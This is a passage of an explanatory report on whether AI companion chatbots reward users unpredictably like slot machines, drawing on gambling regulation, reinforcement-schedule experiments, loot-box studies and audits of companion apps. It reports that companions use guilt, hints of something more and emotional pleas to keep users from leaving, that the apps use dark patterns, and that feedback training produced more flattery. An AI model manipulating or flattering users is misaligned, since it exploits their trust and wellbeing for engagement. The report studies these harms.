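| Customer must bet the bonus repeatedly before withdrawing it | No specific limit | Maximum of 10 times |
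| One offer combines different gambling products | No specific ban | Prohibited |

The new limit on repeat betting means that operators can require at most £1,000 in bets to release a £100 bonus, on games that count in full. Some operators had required customers to bet a bonus 60 times over, which would be £6,000 for the same bonus. Operators can still give some games less weight. If only 30p of each £1 bet on roulette counts, a player must bet about £3,333 to release the £100 bonus. The Commission decided not to review these weightings for now.

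The deleted ban was the closest match in British gambling law to a rule against engagement rewards, because it applied directly to time and frequency. Its removal doesn't show that such rewards are harmless. The Commission struggled to find words that separated harmful incentives from innocuous ones, and it concluded that acceptability depends on the context and effects of each offer. A legislature writing a general ban on engagement rewards in chatbots would face the same problem, without a licensing system to rely on.

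### Loot boxes and consumer law

Regulators also don't have to prove that random rewards are gambling to act against the way a company sells them. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a proposed settlement with HoYoverse over its game Genshin Impact. The game is free to download, but players pay for chances to win powerful characters. They must first convert real money into virtual currency through several steps with different exchange rates.

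The complaint alleged that HoYoverse had collected children's personal information without the required parental consent, misled players about the odds and cost of winning particular characters, and unfairly sold loot boxes to children and teenagers through a confusing system of currencies. Only the second allegation concerned deception about chance. HoYoverse agreed to pay $20 million, though it called many of the allegations inaccurate in a statement quoted in PocketGamer.biz's *Hoyoverse agrees to $20 million settlement with FTC over loot boxes*.

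Under the settlement, HoYoverse can't sell loot boxes to anyone under 16 without a parent's consent. If it sells them for virtual currency, it must also let players pay directly in dollars. Frankfurt Kurnit's *The Cost of Non-Compliance* adds that the company must disclose the odds and the currency exchange rates. It can still sell adults a small chance at a rare character, as long as it doesn't mislead them about the odds or the price.

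Disclosing the odds helps people compare offers, but the rewards remain unpredictable. If a character has a 1% chance of appearing in each box, about 37% of people who buy 100 boxes still won't have it. Players who are shown only the "1%" have to work that out themselves.

Showing a loot box's contents before purchase is a stronger remedy. As part of a 2021 settlement of a consumer lawsuit over Fortnite, its developer, Epic Games, let players see what was in the game's loot boxes before they paid, according to Curatola.

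A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2019 would have gone further by banning some paid loot boxes in games played by minors, but it exempted boxes containing only cosmetic items. Curatola objects that children can want those items just as much, partly because other players pressure them to look experienced. The exemption depends on whether a reward helps someone win the game, which is a poor guide to how much they value it.

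### Compliance

Britain makes compliance with its technical standards a licence condition, and the Commission requires independent testing against some of them. An operator that breaches the reward-scheme condition risks a fine, loss of its licence or prosecution. To use these enforcement powers, a regulator must know which companies to inspect and be able to examine their products. The existence of these powers doesn't show how often operators follow the rules or whether the rules reduce harm.

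*Deep technologies for responsible gambling* (Cardoso, Barroso and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic research and gambling rules from many countries. It finds that most jurisdictions rely on voluntary tools, such as deposit limits and session timers, without systematically enforcing them or checking whether they work. Ontario, for example, encourages operators to show players personalised dashboards and messages, but its regulator doesn't independently audit them.

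Norway's stricter system requires players at its state-owned gambling operator to use a card that tracks their gambling, set limits on time and losses, and stop when the card blocks them. Cardoso and colleagues report that this seems to have lowered rates of problem gambling. But the system limits total use, so its results can't show which reward designs cause the most harm.

The Gambling Commission and the government have commissioned the National Centre for Social Research to evaluate Britain's new incentive rules. The researchers plan to survey gamblers repeatedly and to interview customers and operators. The evaluation could provide some evidence on what happens when a regulator stops prohibiting rewards for how long or how often people gamble, but the effect of that change will be hard to isolate because the limit on repeat betting and the ban on mixed offers took effect on the same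 day.

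## Is unpredictability what makes these rewards harmful?

The comparison between chatbots and slot machines involves three psychological claims: that variable schedules make behaviour persist, that this persistence amounts to addiction, and that addiction can develop without money at stake. There is good experimental evidence that people and animals persist when they are rewarded only some of the time, but it is less clear how much unpredictability adds. The evidence linking persistence to addiction is weaker. Most research on gambling and loot boxes involves money, so it is a poor guide to products that are free to use.

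### Experiments with pigeons

In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), Ferster and Skinner recorded how fast hungry pigeons and a few rats responded for food on different schedules. They logged about a quarter of a billion responses. They used no statistics and judged by eye whether a bird's behaviour had settled. This was reasonable when a change of schedule had a large effect, but many of their comparisons involved only one or two birds.

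One of these comparisons came close to isolating unpredictability. Ferster and Skinner switched two pigeons from a variable-ratio schedule, which required an average of 360 pecks per reward, to a fixed ratio of exactly 360. The average amount of food per peck stayed the same, but the birds began to pause after eating. One took 45 minutes to complete a single run of 360 pecks, and two sessions later it made only 250 pecks in the last 70 minutes. The long pauses disappeared after a return to the variable schedule. A likely reason is that the first peck after a meal might earn food on a variable schedule but never does on a fixed one.

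Another experiment tested whether variable-ratio schedules produce fast pecking because fast pecking brings more food. Ferster and Skinner linked two boxes so that whenever a bird on a variable-ratio schedule earned food, a second bird's next peck also produced food. Both birds ate equally often, but only the first could get food sooner by pecking faster. By the fourth session, the first bird was making two to three pecks a second, while the second was making slightly less than one.

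A second pair of birds did not repeat this result. The bird on the variable-ratio schedule slowed down so much that it failed to complete a run of 1,980 pecks in the last four hours of a session. After a fresh start, it pecked at about the same overall rate as its partner. Ferster and Skinner note that a pigeon will stop pecking if the average number of pecks per reward is too high, and that they had to raise the number gradually to prevent this. An unpredictable schedule therefore doesn't keep an animal responding if rewards are too infrequent.

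Resistance to extinction is the tendency to keep responding after rewards have stopped. Ferster and Skinner measured it by disconnecting the food supply and counting pecks. After a schedule that averaged 173 pecks per reward, one pigeon made about 5,000 more pecks at its old rate before it paused, about 29 times the average number per reward. Results like this underlie the common claim that habits formed on variable-ratio schedules are the hardest to break. But counting pecks doesn't show whether the bird was distressed or harmed.

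### Experiments with simulated slot machines

People also persist for longer after rewards stop if those rewards were intermittent, a pattern known as the partial reinforcement extinction effect. James, O'Malley and Tunney tested it with 122 people from the University of Nottingham in *Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (2016). In each round, participants could bet 3p on a simulated slot machine or skip. The machine paid out on either 30% or 70% of bets, with an average prize of 20p. Once a player had won £10, the machine stopped paying without warning for the last 50 rounds.

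After the wins stopped, players used to winning 30% of the time kept betting for much longer than players used to winning 70% of the time. The win rate accounted for about 42% of the variation that other factors in the design didn't explain (partial η² = 0.419), which is a very large effect for a psychology experiment. At the slower of two speeds, the regression implies that the 70% group placed only about a quarter as many bets as the 30% group.

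Some of this persistence may be sensible. Someone who usually wins 70% of bets has less than a 1% chance of losing four in a row, so four straight losses are a strong sign that something has changed. A player who usually wins 30% of bets would need to lose 13 in a row to have equally strong evidence. The second player may keep betting because it takes longer to notice that the machine has stopped paying.

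The experiment has two other limitations. At these odds, players with the lower win rate needed more than three times as many bets to win £10, so they had also practised more by the time the wins stopped. More importantly for the legal analogy, both machines were random, so the experiment compared rare rewards with frequent ones without testing whether predictability made a difference.

The direct comparisons that James and colleagues review give mixed results. An animal experiment found no difference between fixed, variable and random ratios. More recent studies suggest that random-ratio schedules produce more persistence than fixed ones, particularly when rewards take very many attempts. It is well established that intermittent rewards make behaviour persist. Unpredictability plausibly adds to this effect, but that is less certain. A chatbot that gave a user something valuable after exactly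 every tenth message might also be hard to give up.

### Speed of play

James and colleagues also varied the pause between rounds (3 or 10 seconds). Among players with the lower win rate, those with the longer pause persisted more after the wins stopped. This interaction (partial η² = 0.052) was much smaller than the effect of the win rate, but it gives regulators who slow games down to reduce harm some reason to doubt that this works.

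The experiment doesn't show that slower gambling is more dangerous. Including the 4.5 seconds the reels took to stop, each round lasted about 7.5 seconds in the fast version and 14.5 seconds in the slow one, so players could lose money almost twice as quickly in the fast game. The experiment also couldn't show whether fast play leads people to stay longer, because the game ended 50 rounds after they had won £10 and they couldn't choose to leave earlier or later.

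Comparisons between types of gambling generally suggest that faster products are riskier. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) cites observational studies in which people who gambled on electronic machines sought treatment sooner after starting than other gamblers did. According to James and colleagues, lotteries are very popular, but people see them as carrying little risk of harm. Lotteries and slot machines both offer random prizes, so unpredictability can't explain the difference between them. Speed is an obvious candidate, though the two products also differ in where people play them, how often they pay and how they present the results.

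A pause can also backfire. James and colleagues cite a study in which forced breaks without content aimed at changing gamblers' attitudes or behaviour increased their motivation to continue. They also note that some mobile games use waiting to hook players, offering one free gamble a day and charging for more.

### Near misses

British and American regulators restrict some near misses through rules on reel displays. Near misses clearly affect how people feel, but there is much less evidence that they keep people playing.

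In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (2009), Clark, Lawrence and colleagues asked 40 volunteers to play a two-reel game with a 50p prize. Either the player or the computer picked an icon on the left reel, and the player won if the right reel stopped on the same icon. Players won a sixth of the rounds. In a third of the rounds, the matching icon stopped one place from the winning position, which counted as a near miss.

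When players had picked the icon themselves, they found near misses less pleasant than other losses but reported a stronger desire to continue. The difference in desire was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations of the within-person differences. Near misses had no such effect when the computer had picked the icon. Clark and colleagues suggest that people who make the choice interpret a near miss as a sign of growing skill. A near miss would be such a sign in basketball, where a player can learn from a shot that hits the rim how to adjust the next one, but on a random machine it gives no information about the next result.

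In a second experiment, 15 people played the game while their brains were scanned. Near misses produced more activity than other losses in the ventral striatum and the insula, areas that also responded to wins. Neither experiment measured whether people played for longer.

Experiments that measured this have produced inconsistent results. In their review of 51 studies on near misses and disguised losses, Barton and colleagues found three in which near misses extended a session and three in which they didn't affect how many times people gambled. They still conclude that near misses encourage play. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, are more sceptical, and they identify serious problems in two of the three positive studies:

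- Kassinove and Schare let people play with near misses in 15%, 30% or 45% of rounds, then removed both wins and near misses. The groups went on to play about 6, 10 and 7 more rounds on average. The small, skewed samples make these averages unreliable, and there were no near misses in the rounds that were supposed to show their effect.
- Côté and colleagues placed a near miss before every one of nine wins in the first part of their experiment. There were only 12 near misses in that part, so a player who saw one had a 75% chance of winning the next round. Near misses on a real slot machine don't predict wins.

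Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own test with students, who paid 5 cents a round and won 40 cents in a fifth of rounds. After 300 rounds, the researchers replaced all the wins with either near misses, in which the first two of three circles matched the winning pattern, or "far misses", in which the last two did. The 178 students who played beyond that point didn't play reliably longer with near misses than with far misses (f = 0.11, p = 0.148). The researchers also found no reliable difference in two similar experiments with eight pigeons each.

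These results don't rule out a small effect, because Pisklak and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium one. Their method may also miss real effects. In a further experiment, pigeons learned to respond to a signal that predicted food, but the signal didn't make them peck for longer after the food stopped. The evidence supports at most the claim that near misses can make people want to continue, at least when they feel some control over the result.

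### Losses disguised as wins

Mike Dixon's group at the University of Waterloo did much of the research on losses disguised as wins, in which a machine presents a payout smaller than the stake as a win. Barton and colleagues found five studies, several by this group, in which players who had experienced these losses overestimated how often they had won. In two of the studies, the size of the overestimate depended on how many disguised losses the player had seen.

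The sounds appear to cause part of the effect. *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour* (Scarfe, Stange and Dixon, 2020) used a realistic simulator to compare the usual cheerful sounds with negative ones. Gamblers tend to pause after a win before starting the next spin. With negative sounds, the pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses, and players could give lower estimates of how often they had won.

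The evidence that disguised losses mislead players is stronger than the evidence for near misses, because researchers can compare a player's estimate of their wins with the true number. There is less evidence linking disguised losses to addiction. Players tend to prefer machines with many lines, which produce disguised losses, but these machines also differ from single-line ones in other ways that could explain the preference.

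The sounds don't change the reward schedule, so unpredictability can't explain their effect. A ban on variable-ratio schedules wouldn't address this problem, but Britain's ban on celebrating such losses does so directly.

### Loot boxes and problem gambling

Loot boxes let researchers study random rewards in ordinary life. Most studies ask people how much they spend on loot boxes and then measure problem gambling, meaning gambling that people struggle to control or that harms them. *A longitudinal replication study testing migration from video game loot boxes* (Palmer, Brooks and Clark, 2025) cites a 2021 meta-analysis by Garea and colleagues that found a modest correlation between the two (r = 0.26). Spending on loot boxes therefore accounts for about 7% of the variation in problem gambling scores (0.26 squared).

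Who volunteers for these studies doesn't fully explain the correlation between loot boxes and problem gambling. *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling* (Zendle and Cairns, 2018) reported a link in a large survey, but gamers who sign up for a study of loot boxes may be unusual. Zendle and Cairns therefore surveyed another 1,172 gamers who hadn't chosen to join a loot-box study and didn't know its aims. *Loot boxes are again linked to problem gambling* (2019) reports a similar link, with η² = 0.051, or about 5% of the variation.

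Such a correlation has at least three possible explanations. Loot boxes may lead to gambling problems by accustoming players to paying for random rewards. People who already have gambling problems may spend more on loot boxes because they find it hard to control their spending on anything that resembles gambling. Or a third factor, such as impulsivity, may lead to both gambling problems and loot box spending.

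*The relationship between problem gambling, excessive gaming, psychological distress and spending on loot boxes*, a survey of people in New Zealand, Australia and the United States, favours the reverse explanation. According to the paper, if gambling problems drive spending on loot boxes, there is little reason to keep children away from them, and limits on spending might be enough to protect people at risk. But if loot boxes cause gambling problems, exposure itself could be dangerous, especially for children.

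Surveys taken at one point in time can't settle this. All the studies that Montiel, Basterra-González and colleagues (2022) reviewed in *Loot box engagement* were of this type, and some of the samples overrepresented people with gambling problems. More recent studies have followed people over time. Brooks and Clark (2023) found that among young adults who didn't gamble, those who spent more on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling six months later. González-Cabrera and colleagues found that Spanish adolescents who engaged more with loot boxes later gambled more online and had more symptoms of problem gambling.

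Palmer and colleagues ran their replication in British Columbia with gamers aged 19 to 25. Of the 83 who said they didn't currently gamble, 54 completed a second survey six months later, and seven of these had started gambling. Each doubling of spending on loot boxes was associated with 31% higher odds of starting, but with only seven cases this could easily have been chance (p = 0.118). A Bayesian analysis estimated the increase at 27% and found moderate support for a real effect. However, that analysis used Brooks and Clark's results as its starting point, so it is better understood as a combination of the two studies than as independent confirmation.

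They found a clearer relationship when they looked at spending. People who had spent more on loot boxes at the start spent more on gambling over the next six months (p = 0.005). Spending on items with known contents, such as a particular outfit, didn't predict gambling once the researchers accounted for loot-box spending. This is some of the best evidence that randomness matters, because it compares two ways of spending money in the same games.

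Even so, players chose which kind of item to buy. Someone who enjoys taking chances might buy loot boxes at 19 and lottery tickets at 20 without the first causing the second. Also, 35 of the 83 non-gamblers had gambled at some point in the past, so some may have been returning to a habit. The studies that follow people over time make it less likely that the reverse explanation accounts for the whole correlation, but they don't rule out a common cause. The British Columbia study measured gambling but not gambling problems, so only the Spanish study of the three provides evidence on later symptoms.

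### Persistence and addiction

The diagnostic criteria for gambling disorder include failed attempts to stop and chasing losses, which resemble persistence after rewards have ended. James and colleagues suggest that their experiment captures part of this process. They cite a study in which frequent gamblers took longer than recreational gamblers to stop responding after intermittent rewards. In their own data, more impulsive players also persisted longer.

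But people can persist without being addicted. A student who places 20 more 3p bets after the machine stops paying hasn't lost control. A diagnosis of addiction requires the behaviour to cause significant harm or distress, which a single session on a simulated slot machine can't measure. It is also unclear whether frequent gamblers gamble often because they are more persistent, or became more persistent through years of gambling.

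Clark and colleagues estimate that gambling becomes dysfunctional in 1% to 5% of people. Every gambler faces random rewards, so those rewards alone can't be sufficient to cause addiction. They may still contribute, in combination with a person's vulnerabilities and with features such as speed, easy access and misleading displays. Finding a variable-ratio schedule in a product therefore gives a regulator reason to look for harm, but isn't in itself evidence of harm.

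### Rewards without money

Nearly all the human studies described here involve money. Players of the simulated slot machines won or lost small sums, and the loot-box studies mostly measured spending. The pigeons were hungry and worked for food, so their rewards mattered to them too. Palmer and colleagues point out that people behave differently when they gamble with valueless play money, so results from real gambling may not apply to free products.

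The harms may also differ. According to Palmer and colleagues, excessive use of loot boxes mainly causes financial harm, such as chasing losses and borrowing money. Excessive video gaming more typically involves social withdrawal and poor sleep. The World Health Organization formally recognised gaming disorder in 2019, which suggests that people can lose control of an activity without betting on it. But this doesn't show that variable rewards cause the disorder, since games also offer company, a sense of progress and an escape from other problems.

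An AI companion that costs nothing per message is closer to a video game than to a slot machine in this respect. A gambler who has lost £200 may keep playing to win it back, but someone who gets ten dull replies from a chatbot has lost a few minutes and has no money to recover by sending another message. If such a product causes harm, it is more likely to do so through lost sleep, neglected relationships or emotional dependence, and studies of slot machines provide little information about these.

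A better test would randomly assign people to two versions of a free product. Both versions would give equally valuable rewards equally often, but one would follow a predictable schedule and the other an unpredictable one. Researchers would follow both groups for months and measure time spent, sleep, relationships and failed attempts to cut down. If the groups used the product equally but the unpredictable version caused more harm, a measure of engagement would not detect the difference. If both versions caused the same harm, a ban on variable rewards would target the wrong feature.

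## Do AI companions reward their users unpredictably?

Some AI companions do, mainly through features built around the chat. At least one popular app lets users spend in-app currency on random draws of collectible cards, much like a loot box. The chat itself is harder to classify. Replies vary, but most are warm, and a companion that pleases its user on nearly every turn provides something closer to continuous reinforcement than to the unpredictable rewards of a slot machine. No published study seems to have measured how often, or in what pattern, companions' replies give users something they value.

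### Points, cards and daily gifts

The most detailed evidence on product features comes from an audit by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) started with more than 130 apps and picked the five with the most users among those that simulate relationships and let people customise a character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

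In November 2025, one researcher followed the same script in each app. The researcher created an account and a character, explored the free features, bought some in-app currency and a subscription, and then cancelled. The researcher also stayed away from each app for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what it would do. For the stages after sign-up, two team members annotated each app independently and then compared their annotations.

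The audit found 276 dark patterns, which are interfaces that skew people's choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense. Of these, 87 involved information, such as missing details about a subscription, and 100 involved choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X" for declining. The other 89 fitted neither category. The AI Accountability Lab's policy brief *AI Companions* (July 2026) treats the use of such designs as sufficient evidence of the designer's intent. That inference is weak, because the audit's definition applies regardless of intent.

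The total of 276 is a poor guide to variable rewards. Nomi has no games, levels or shop, yet the annotators recorded 50 dark patterns in it, only slightly fewer than the 59 in Linky, which has slot-machine mini-games. Many of the patterns concern prices and subscriptions, and the audit has no separate category for rewards. The individual features are more informative, but Rauh and colleagues didn't classify the features' reward schedules, so the last column here is inferred from their descriptions.

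| Feature | Apps | Likely schedule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random draws of cards of varying rarity | Linky | Random ratio, if the odds stay constant |
| Slot-machine mini-games | Linky | Random ratio, if they work like real slots |
| Currency for the first visit each day | Replika, Linky, Paradot | Close to fixed interval |
| Relationship levels that unlock features | Replika, Linky, Paradot | Fixed ratio, if each level takes a set number of actions |
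| Currency for turning on notifications | Linky, Paradot | Probably a single reward |
| Currency for creating popular characters | Linky, HiWaifu, Paradot | Depends on what other users do |

The card draws are the clearest case. Games companies call this design "gacha", after Japanese vending machines that dispense a random toy. A user who pays for a draw without knowing what will come out is in much the same position as someone opening a loot box. Only one of the five apps had this feature. The audit doesn't report the odds of getting a rare card, or whether Linky guarantees one after enough failures. Two annotators disagreed about whether the lack of a gacha warning was a dark pattern.

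Daily gifts are more common and quite predictable. The user knows that the first visit of the day will earn some currency and that a second visit won't. Linky put its daily gift on the subscription page, so people who collected it were likely to see the offers each time. This could sell subscriptions effectively without any element of chance.

Relationship levels are harder to classify. In Paradot, users earn "relationship points" that raise their level with a character, and in all three apps with levels, a higher level can unlock features such as more "intimacy". If users can see how many points they need, the reward is predictable, like a free coffee from a café stamp card. But the auditors saw Paradot move a user up a level suddenly and without explanation. Even if the software follows a fixed rule, users who can't see that rule may experience the rewards as random.

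All five apps also encouraged regular visits, for example by sending notifications or having the character express worry about the user's absence. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive. Such notifications, like messages from friends, are closer to an interval schedule than to the ratio schedule of a slot machine.

The audit covers a new user's first encounter with each app, so it could have missed features that appear after weeks of use. It also describes designs without testing their effects on people, and the apps may have changed since November 2025.

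### Random replies

A companion's conversation can offer another set of user rewards, such as praise, affection, a good joke or a surprising turn in a story. These vary partly because of how a language model writes. The model builds a reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, z, and the software usually picks one at random with probability

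P(token i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the software picks a word other than the highest-scoring one. Suppose a character's reply begins "I'm so" and the only candidates for the next word are "happy", which scores 2, and "tired", which scores 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "happy" 73% of the time. At 0.5 it picks "happy" 88% of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, almost always. Each word affects the ones that follow, so the same message can lead to quite different replies.

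Whether an AI companion chooses its words randomly doesn't determine whether it rewards users unpredictably. A lonely user may be equally pleased to read "I missed you" or "It's so good to have you back", in which case both are rewards and the reward schedule is continuous. A model that always picks the top-scoring word can still reward users unpredictably, because they can't foresee how it will respond to something new.

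The button that regenerates a reply is the closest thing in a chat to a slot machine's lever. Each press draws a new reply to the same message. If each press has the same chance of delighting the user, the rewards follow a random-ratio schedule.

However, a user who dislikes the results can rewrite the message or change the character's description, which may improve the odds, while a slot player can do nothing to make a win more likely. The user also decides what counts as a win. And people may press the button for practical reasons, such as to replace a reply that contradicts the story so far. Chai's retry rate counts all these requests, whether the user is hoping for a thrill or correcting a mistake.

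### What people who feel addicted describe

If unpredictable replies were the main attraction of chatbots, people who struggle to stop using them might be expected to mention this. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed Reddit posts and comments about this struggle. They found posts using keyword searches and a language model, checked them by hand, and collected up to three top comments on each. Of the resulting 794 entries, they analysed 334 from 14 forums. Three researchers coded the entries for symptoms, attractions and design features, with fairly good agreement in the final trial round (Fleiss's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect).

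The largest group, with 125 entries, described what the researchers call escapist roleplay, in which people become absorbed in fictional worlds and characters. The researchers linked this to customisation and the option to run many chats at once. Another 86 entries described emotional attachment to a chatbot as a partner, friend or therapist, which the researchers linked to the chatbot's agreeableness and humanlike appeals to emotion. Only 13 entries described compulsive questioning, which they linked to instant answers. The remaining entries had no clear type.

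Shen and colleagues argue that all three types depend on the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. A slot machine, by contrast, usually doesn't give players what they want. An earlier analysis by two of the same researchers listed non-deterministic replies among the features that might encourage addictive use, but the later study doesn't link that feature to any of the three types.

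The accounts contain some hint of unpredictability. One person said that AI search had harmed their attention span more than Instagram or YouTube had, because the variety of new responses was unmatched. But variety differs from intermittent reward, since varied responses may all be rewarding.

The study's evidence on recovery also suggests that people wanted particular experiences. Among those absorbed in roleplay, 18 of 19 entries about switching to hobbies or similar activities, such as writing stories, drawing or roleplaying with people, described the switch as helpful. Across all types, 13 entries described simply trying to break the habit as helpful and 15 as unhelpful. The numbers are small, but they are easier to explain if people missed the stories than if they missed unpredictable rewards.

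But people can be poor judges of why they keep doing something. A slot player may talk about relaxation or a big win without mentioning the random-ratio schedule, even if the schedule has a strong effect. The study is therefore only weak evidence against variable rewards playing a role. It also can't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected people who reported it.

The entries describe more than heavy use. Of the 197 that mentioned symptoms, 63 reported conflict with other parts of life and 45 reported failed attempts to cut down. Critics cited by Shen and colleagues doubt that "chatbot addiction" is a useful concept, because they see too little evidence of lasting impairment. Anonymous posts can't settle that dispute, because nobody diagnosed the people who wrote them.

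### Replies to goodbye

Some companions try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested this by having GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. After GPT-4o and the companion had exchanged four messages, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two coders then checked the replies for six manipulative tactics, including guilt, hints of something worth staying for, and acting as if the user couldn't leave.

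The coders found at least one tactic in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37%. They found none on the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation. Companions built on language models therefore do not inevitably try to keep users from leaving.

The Character.AI figure is for a service whose future is now uncertain. In October, the company announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy and would shut the platform down unless a buyer would keep it running. It blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. Several families had sued, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. On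 3 December, *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (Dent, 2026) reported a sale to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC.

The audit's percentages measure how common the tactics are across conversations, so a figure like Replika's 31% doesn't establish that one user would get an emotional response to about one goodbye in three, on a variable schedule. The researchers started each test with a new account or a fresh conversation, and on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI they picked popular characters at random. If 59% of PolyBuzz's characters always used these tactics and the rest never did, the audit would have produced the same result, although nobody talking to a single character would have experienced any unpredictability.

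In an experiment with 1,161 adults, De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work. Each participant chatted with a custom-built companion for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and participants could stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
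| --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in the story | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Every manipulative message kept people longer than the neutral one. The largest difference was about 80 seconds, which is small for a single conversation but could add up for someone who chats several times a day. In three sets of real chats, only 12% to 23% of conversations contained a goodbye, although the share rose above half in some of the longest.

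People didn't seem to stay because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the hint, while anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and many participants were being polite to the AI companion.

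A second experiment gives reason to doubt that reward schedules explain these results. De Freitas and colleagues varied how long 1,160 people chatted before saying goodbye, and the hint worked about as well after 5 minutes as after 15. A schedule affects behaviour through repeated experience of rewards, but the hint worked the first time people saw it. De Freitas and colleagues also distinguish these tactics from reward loops. A hint may still become part of a schedule if a companion uses it for months and what follows is only sometimes worth hearing, but a single-session experiment can't test that.

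Prolonging a chat can also drive customers away. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same replies or a neutral one and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The average was 74 for the reply in which the character grabbed the user's arm, 46 for the neutral reply, and 43 for the hint, which was therefore no worse than the neutral reply. The hint was also the most effective at prolonging the chat, so a company that wanted to keep people talking without driving them away would have reason to choose it.

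### Constant affection

The main objection to the slot-machine comparison is that companions rarely withhold affection. Rauh and colleagues found that characters often declared a connection with the user, showed vulnerability or pined for them from the start of the conversation. Shen and colleagues describe chatbots' positivity as "predictable and resolute". If nearly every message gets a warm response, the reinforcement is continuous, and a law aimed at variable rewards would target the wrong mechanism.

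One of the Reddit accounts fits this objection well. A user frustrated with Character.AI's filter on sexual content moved to an unfiltered chatbot, and their compulsive use then escalated. Under the slot-machine theory, a filter that sometimes blocked the reward might have strengthened the habit. This user had more trouble when the reward became reliable, though a single account could have many explanations.

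The experiments on extinction also apply poorly to companions, because a companion's rewards usually don't stop. Someone who deletes the app and reinstalls it a week later finds the character as affectionate as before. Intermittent rewards aren't needed to explain why people return to something that still rewards them.

Replika is a rare example of an AI companion that stopped providing a reward. When the company removed erotic roleplay, users reported reactions resembling grief, according to De Freitas and colleagues. People also grieve for dependable things, so the reaction is evidence of attachment but doesn't show whether the earlier rewards were unpredictable.

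The best reply to the objection is that a warm reply may not be a rewarding one. People get used to pleasant responses, and a compliment that arrives after every message may soon mean very little. Suppose 95 of a companion's 100 replies are kind, but only eight recall something important or take a story somewhere exciting. The user gets kindness almost every time, but gets one of those eight replies only about once in every 12 or 13 messages and can't tell which message will bring one. If those eight replies are what keep the person coming back, the comparison with gambling still makes sense.

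That reply is plausible, but it can make the theory too hard to disprove. Conversations with friends, novels and football matches also have occasional high points. Almost any varied experience looks like a variable-ratio schedule if researchers decide afterwards which moments count as rewards. To test the claim, they would have to define the reward in advance and check whether people return for it.

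There is some evidence that quality varies. In the five apps, Rauh and colleagues recorded 25 cases of poor model output, 33 software bugs and 7 problems that could have been either. App store reviewers complained that characters forgot what they had been told. A companion that usually forgets a user's sister but occasionally asks about her could reward the user unpredictably. However, many of these complaints came with ratings of three stars or fewer, which suggests that lapses put people off. Ferster and Skinner's pigeons also stopped pecking when food became too scarce.

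Affection can vary by design as well. Linky has a category for possessive and obsessive characters. On an app with enough customisation, a user could ask for an aloof character who rarely gives compliments. That user would have chosen an intermittent reward schedule, perhaps because a compliment from such a character feels earned. None of the three studies reports how many people prefer characters like this.

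The objection is therefore persuasive for ordinary warmth, but it doesn't apply to Linky's card draws, and we can't tell whether it applies to the rare replies that people value most. It also doesn't show that companions are safe, since people in the Reddit study reported conflict and relapse while describing a product that gave them almost anything they asked for.

### What nobody has measured

The average rate of memorable replies doesn't show whether they come on a fixed or a random schedule. A companion that gives a memorable reply to every fifth message has the same average as one that gives them at random a fifth of the time. Telling them apart requires looking at the order of replies within one person's conversations.

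The existing studies didn't measure how predictably users receive replies they value. De Freitas and colleagues recorded one reply per conversation, Rauh and colleagues sent a small number of messages as a new user, and Shen and colleagues relied on what people remembered. A suitable study would follow the same users over many sessions and ask which replies they valued. Researchers could then check whether the gaps between those replies were predictable, and whether users with less predictable gaps found it harder to stop.

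*INTIMA* (2025), a test of how chatbots behave as companions, has labels for replies that flatter users, claim human qualities, isolate people from others or try to keep them talking. Software could apply labels like these to long conversations to show how such behaviour varies. But the labels describe what the chatbot does, and the same flattery may delight one user and bore another, so researchers would still need evidence from users to identify what rewards them.

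## Does training on engagement signals produce such rewards?

Training on engagement signals could in principle produce unpredictable rewards, but none of the studies cited here shows it happening. If people return more often to a chatbot that rewards them unpredictably, a company that trains for return visits may end up building one, even if nobody planned it. In the cases companies and researchers have documented, training on user feedback mostly produced more praise.

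### The engagement objective

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a model follows when choosing what to do next. A chatbot's policy gives each possible reply a probability, based on the conversation so far. An engagement objective scores the policy by how much people use the product under it. The usual form is expected discounted engagement:

J(π) = E[e₀ + γe₁ + γ²e₂ + …] = E[Σₜ γᵗeₜ]

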